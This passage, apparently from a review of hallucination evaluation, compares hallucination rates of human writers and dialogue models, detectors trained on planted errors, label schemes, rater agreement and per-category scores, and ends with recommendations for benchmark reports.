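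| | Human writers | CTRL | DoHA | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7 | 31.0 | 39.6 | 66.0 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| Uncooperative | 8.5 | 42.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Full or partial | 62.0 | 36.0 | 68.5 | 81.2 |
| Full, partial or uncooperative | 70.5 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 84.8 |

If only full hallucinations count as failures, the human writers do best. If partial hallucinations also count, CTRL leads by 26 points. If uncooperative replies count as well, the human writers come first again and CTRL drops to third, although the 2.4-point gap between CTRL and DoHA is too small to mean much in samples of this size.

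People often added a remark of their own to a fact from the text, which makes a reply partly hallucinated. CTRL rarely did this, but its training favoured overlap with the text, and it often copied long passages that did not fit the conversation. The last row is probably closest to what a user cares about, but more than half of the failures in CTRL's 78 percent total contained nothing invented.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the human replies came from the training part of the dataset and the model replies from the test part. The reversal also occurs only on Wizard of Wikipedia. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, people and CTRL are within two points whether or not partial hallucinations count. On TopicalChat, however, DoHA's rate of full hallucinations is 17.5 points lower than GPT-2's, but the gap shrinks to one point when partial hallucinations also count.

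The paper itself confuses the two totals. It reports that GPT-2's rate of "full hallucination" is 19.2 points higher than the human writers', but that figure is the increase in full and partial hallucinations combined. The increase in full hallucinations alone is 46.3 points.

Excluding opinions from a benchmark would probably improve the scores of GPT-2 and DoHA more than CTRL's. The unsupported content from GPT-2 and DoHA was mostly disclosure (opinions, feelings and experiences). CTRL had learned to avoid the pronouns used in such remarks, and it mostly added unsupported facts instead.

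### Detectors trained on different planted errors

The types of error in a training set may also affect how well a detector works on real replies. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small language model, T5-base, on three sets of planted errors and tested each version on the same 312 replies from their GPT-4 chatbot. The table shows each version's macro-F1 and the KL divergence between the planted errors in its training set and the chatbot's own errors.

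| Training data | KL divergence from the chatbot's errors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 1.527 | 0.625 |
| HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.702 |
| Rewritten chatbot replies | 0.340 | 0.762 |

The detector did better when the mix of errors was closer, as one would expect if error types matter. But three datasets would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in other ways.

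FADE and HaluEval use human replies as their faithful examples, even when those replies contain unsupported names. In the third set, GPT-4 wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated versions, and it also wrote the test replies. A detector trained on HaluEval could learn to distinguish ChatGPT's prose from a person's, which would not help on this test.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of their method at a time, shows how much the faithful examples matter. When they replaced the generated faithful replies with the chatbot's original ones, macro-F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683. The planted errors were the same in both cases, so error types cannot explain the drop. The detector had scored 0.060 higher than the one trained on HaluEval, but after this change it scored slightly lower. The likely cause is wrong labels, since even fewer of the original replies were faithful than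 of the rewritten ones.

A better-controlled experiment would keep the source replies and the faithful examples fixed and change only the type of planted error. Xie and colleagues came closer to this when they left wrong entities out of the training data. Their test is better evidence that error types matter, though its test errors were also planted.

A detector that was not trained on planted errors can outscore one that was. SCALE, an existing method that checks a reply against sections of the source, scored 0.687 without such training, higher than the detector trained on FADE.

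### When "I don't know" counts as a hallucination

Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on BEGIN, which labels replies "fully attributable", "not fully attributable" or "generic". Their method reached a macro-F1 of 0.473. A detector trained on BEGIN-Adversarial, a planted dataset by BEGIN's creators, reached 0.459, and GPT-4 with a simple prompt reached 0.323. The 0.014 lead over the BEGIN-Adversarial detector is small, especially since Zhang and colleagues made their training examples from replies in BEGIN's own development set.

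Generic replies make up only 6.4 percent of BEGIN but account for a third of the macro-F1 score.

Scores on BEGIN also depend on how researchers convert other labels into BEGIN's three categories. Dziri and colleagues tested models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They converted "implies" to attributable, "contradicts" to not attributable, and "neutral" to generic. But "Inception won four Academy Awards" is neutral towards a source that does not mention awards, and under BEGIN's definitions such a reply is not attributable. A model that correctly labelled it neutral would therefore be marked wrong.

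A T5 model trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, scored 34.6 out of 100, while one trained on BEGIN-Adversarial scored 45.9. Dziri and colleagues attribute the gap to inference datasets' focus on direct contradictions. The translation of "neutral" may also account for some of it.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues used a detector with only two labels, trained on OpenDialKG replies, and merged BEGIN's "generic" and "not fully attributable" labels into a single "hallucination" category. Their detector scored 0.518, GPT-4 0.543 and random guessing 0.455. GPT-4 had been well behind in the first test and was now slightly ahead. The merger could explain this change, but so could the training data, because the first test's detector was trained on BEGIN replies and this one was not. GPT-4's higher score than in the first test does not show that it detected hallucinations better, since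 two labels are easier to guess than three.

Merging the three labels into two changes what the benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues had not counted small talk on OpenDialKG as hallucination, but under the merged labels, "I don't know about that" is a hallucination. A system that gave this answer to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero with three labels and 100 percent with two.

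Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for separating expressed uncertainty from confident errors, because expressing uncertainty warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. They surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination. Twenty-three said researchers should make this distinction, but only four said their own work had.

Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, using questions without a supplied text. The detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. If this holds in dialogue, a benchmark that counts "I don't know" as a hallucination will overstate how well detectors find the errors that mislead people.

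The labels in that study apply to a question, not to a single reply, which complicates the finding. The researchers asked the model each question in many wordings and labelled the question "uncertain" if the model never answered correctly and expressed uncertainty at least once. A question could get this label even if the model's reply to the original wording was a confident error. Some of the flags on "uncertain" questions may therefore have been correct.

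### Detection by type of error

A detector's overall score can hide large differences in performance between categories. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter detector in *HAD*, which chooses among eleven types of hallucination and "no hallucination".

| Category | Test samples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural incoherence | 197 | 89.7 |
| Baseless information | 127 | 84.8 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 81.5 |
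| Contradiction within output | 152 | 74.5 |
| Contradiction with input | 150 | 71.4 |
| Information omission | 95 | 70.7 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 70.5 |
| Task type inconsistency | 40 | 63.1 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | 102 | 47.1 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 35.9 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 26.9 |

The two lowest scores are for the categories that would include "Steven Spielberg directed Inception" and, probably, "Leonardo DiCaprio directed Christopher Nolan". The detector often labelled such errors "no hallucination", which the researchers attribute to its limited knowledge. Searching Wikipedia for a relevant paragraph and giving it to the detector raised the score for inference errors to 52.2, but the score for recall errors only to 37.8. Missing knowledge may therefore not fully explain the low scores, unless the search often found the wrong paragraph.

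The detector correctly labeled 72 percent of the faithfulness errors (the first seven types in the scheme) and 47 percent of the factuality errors. A benchmark's designer could therefore move the overall score anywhere between these two figures by changing the proportion of each kind of error.

The ranking of the categories is more reliable than their exact scores. The twelve F1 scores, including the one for "no hallucination", average 66.9, but the same model's macro-F1 in the paper's main results is 76.3.

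The detector was 89.1 percent accurate at identifying whether a text contained any hallucination on its own test set, where half the texts did. On HaluEval's planted dialogue errors, it scored 82.3 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for GPT-4o. On HaluEval's general set, which contains real replies from language models, it scored 79.9 percent and GPT-4o scored 81.3 percent.

It did much worse on FaithBench, a collection of summaries by language models. Its balanced accuracy there, the average of its accuracy on faulty and sound texts, was 51.9 percent, barely better than guessing. The planted training data may partly explain this, though summarisation is also a different task from dialogue.

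Training on eleven labels had no consistent effect on yes-or-no detection. A version trained on two labels did slightly worse on the project's own test set (87.8 percent) but better on FaithBench (57.7).

An average can also hide failure on rare categories. *Temporal Graph Network* (2026) reports that its detector, on DiaHalu's conversations, had F1 scores of 0.66 for reasoning errors, 0.33 for non-factual statements, 0.16 for overreliance, 0.02 for incoherence and zero for irrelevance. The reported average of 0.53 gives common labels more weight. If all labels counted equally, including the one for error-free samples, the average would be about 0.31.

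Two recent studies of financial question answering found similar differences. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1 percent of overt numerical errors but about 46 percent of covert ones. Those rates exclude every case on which the two annotators disagreed, which was 8 out of 150 at the overt level and 24 and 40 at the two covert levels. The results for covert errors therefore leave out many of the hardest cases.

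*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested whether nine features of an answer predict that a detector will miss its hallucination. For "instruction drift", answers that kept more of the correct numbers were more likely to escape detection, but in another category they were less likely to. For wrong entities, none of the features predicted a miss. Adjusting a detector to catch one type of hallucination may therefore leave its detection of another type unchanged or make it worse.

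Stronger models also detect some categories of error better than others. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an assistant. Another model wrote the summaries, and nobody planted errors in them. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 78 percent for events in the wrong order and 71 percent for words attributed to the wrong speaker. For "changed meaning", which includes replacing mushrooms with tofu in a recipe request, GPT-5 scored 55 percent and Claude scored 52 percent. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes of meaning that the study's annotators counted as errors.

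### Errors that fit two labels

Some of these differences arise because the categories overlap. Ramnath and colleagues object that in an earlier scheme, TofuEval, the label "contradiction" also fits any sentence with a wrong name or tense. Two of their own ten categories also overlap, although they describe all ten as mutually exclusive. "Missed conversation" covers any information the summary leaves out, so it includes every "missed turn". This overlap does little harm in their dataset because annotators answered yes or no for each category separately. If annotators had been limited to one label per summary, the count for each category would have depended on which label they preferred.

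Ramnath and colleagues tested how much the definition of hallucination matters by giving four models the same summaries with four different definitions. Each model's balanced accuracy varied by 3 to 7 points depending on the definition. The new scheme's definitions worked best for two models, including Claude. GPT-5 did about equally well with an older scheme, and Llama 3.1 did best with a basic definition that mentioned only contradictions and new information. The human labels followed the new scheme, which gave its definitions an advantage. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the test used only 192 summaries.

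The hallucination rate in these summaries depends just as much on the definition. The researchers counted at least one hallucination in 70.3 percent of them. They did not count omissions, which *HAD* counts as hallucinations if the task requires the missing detail. Under the strictest rule, 73.4 percent of the summaries omit something. Counting every omission as a hallucination would raise the rate to between 73.4 and 100 percent, depending on how many summaries have both faults.

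Category names don't reliably show what different schemes have in common. *Mycelium* compares many schemes and finds that their categories rarely match one to one. For example, an "out-of-article" error in the FRANK benchmark may be "invented" or "unverifiable" in FAVA-Bench. Researchers who combine datasets must therefore relabel the examples or use broader categories.

Finer categories also give raters more opportunities to disagree. In the earlier example, two raters agreed on 50 faithful replies and 30 hallucinated ones out of 100, for a kappa of 0.583. Suppose each rater then labels half of the 40 replies they called hallucinated as intrinsic and half as extrinsic. If they choose the same type for 20 of the 30 replies that both call hallucinated, they agree on 70 replies instead of 80. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so kappa falls to (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.464.

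Splitting a category can never increase raw agreement, but it can increase kappa if the new boundary is clear. If the raters chose the same type for all 30, kappa would rise to 0.643, because a third label makes agreement by chance less likely. In the FRANK study of news summaries, agreement was lower on the type of error than on whether a sentence was factual, which is the more usual result.

Overlap is harder to study in datasets that allow only one error per example. *HAD* handles a single faulty passage at a time, although it notes that real texts often contain several. Burdisso and colleagues planted one type of fault in each conversation and did not test their detectors on combinations. A good score on such data does not show how a detector would handle a reply that names the wrong director and also invents a booking.

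### What raters mark as wrong

The annotation method can change the hallucination count even when the definition stays the same. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding errors in 150 Chinese answers written by language models. In the original dataset, annotators had highlighted the incorrect words. In the new experiment, 40 participants corrected the answers, and the researchers treated every deleted word or symbol as hallucinated.

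Annotators found more errors by rewriting than by highlighting. When at least half of them had to agree, they identified an average of 269 hallucinated tokens (words or parts of words) per answer by rewriting and 195 by highlighting. When all had to agree, the averages were 157 and 30. Raw agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting.

Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Each answer had four rewriters but up to six highlighters, and six people are less likely than four to all agree. The rewriters could also use Google or GPT-4o, while the highlighters had only Wikipedia.

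People also delete words that are not false. In one example, a model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of the film the model named but irrelevant to *Lights Out*. One wrong name therefore added a whole sentence to the count of hallucinated words. Rewriting encourages people to read carefully, but its totals measure how much text needs to change, which may be more than the text that is false.

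A detector that marks words has a similar problem. In an example from *Mycelium*, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

Its researchers also tested scoring rules on human annotations, treating one person's marks as the prediction and everyone else's as the reference. In 376 cases, that person had marked only part of a passage that others had marked. These cases averaged 0.032 under a rule requiring exact boundaries, 0.605 under one based on shared characters, and 1.000 under one that checks only whether each marked stretch lies inside the reference. The third rule is easy to exploit, since marking a single character in each passage also earns a perfect score. The researchers recommend using it together with a measure of overlap.

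### What a benchmark report should include

Many papers leave out the information needed to make such comparisons. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. In 11 papers it was unclear which source the raters had checked the text against, and 27 gave no figure for agreement between raters. Only two reported low agreement, perhaps because researchers with poor figures chose not to publish them.

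Schmidtová and colleagues ask researchers to state what they check a text against, whether an error must contradict that reference or can go beyond it, and how finely they divide errors into types. They also urge reviewers not to reject a paper for low annotator agreement if the researchers took care over quality and discussed the result, since some judgments are subjective.

The cases above suggest several more rules for dialogue benchmarks:

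- State the unit. "Steven Spielberg directed Inception, which came out in 2010" is one faulty reply out of one, one false claim out of two, or two wrong words out of nine.
- Publish full and partial hallucinations separately, and do the same for opinions, admissions of ignorance and unhelpful replies. Readers can add categories together, but they cannot take a total apart.
- Say whether a reply can have more than one label. If it cannot, say which label takes priority.
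- Publish the size of the residual category. In ASAPP's study, leaving out the 31 percent of chatbot errors with no named pattern would raise the share of added attributes from 54 to 78 percent without a single reply changing.
- Give the number of examples, the raters' agreement and the detector's score for each category. State how any average weights them.
- Say whether the errors are planted or real, and who or what wrote the faithful examples.

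A short entry for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia could state that two linguists judged 200 whole replies from the test set against the supplied passage alone and counted unsupported opinions as hallucinations. It would then list 31.0 percent full hallucinations, 5.0 percent partial, 42.0 percent uncooperative, 19.5 percent supported and cooperative, and 2.5 percent generic. Developers could use these figures to calculate the score they need, whether they consider copied passages harmless or useless.
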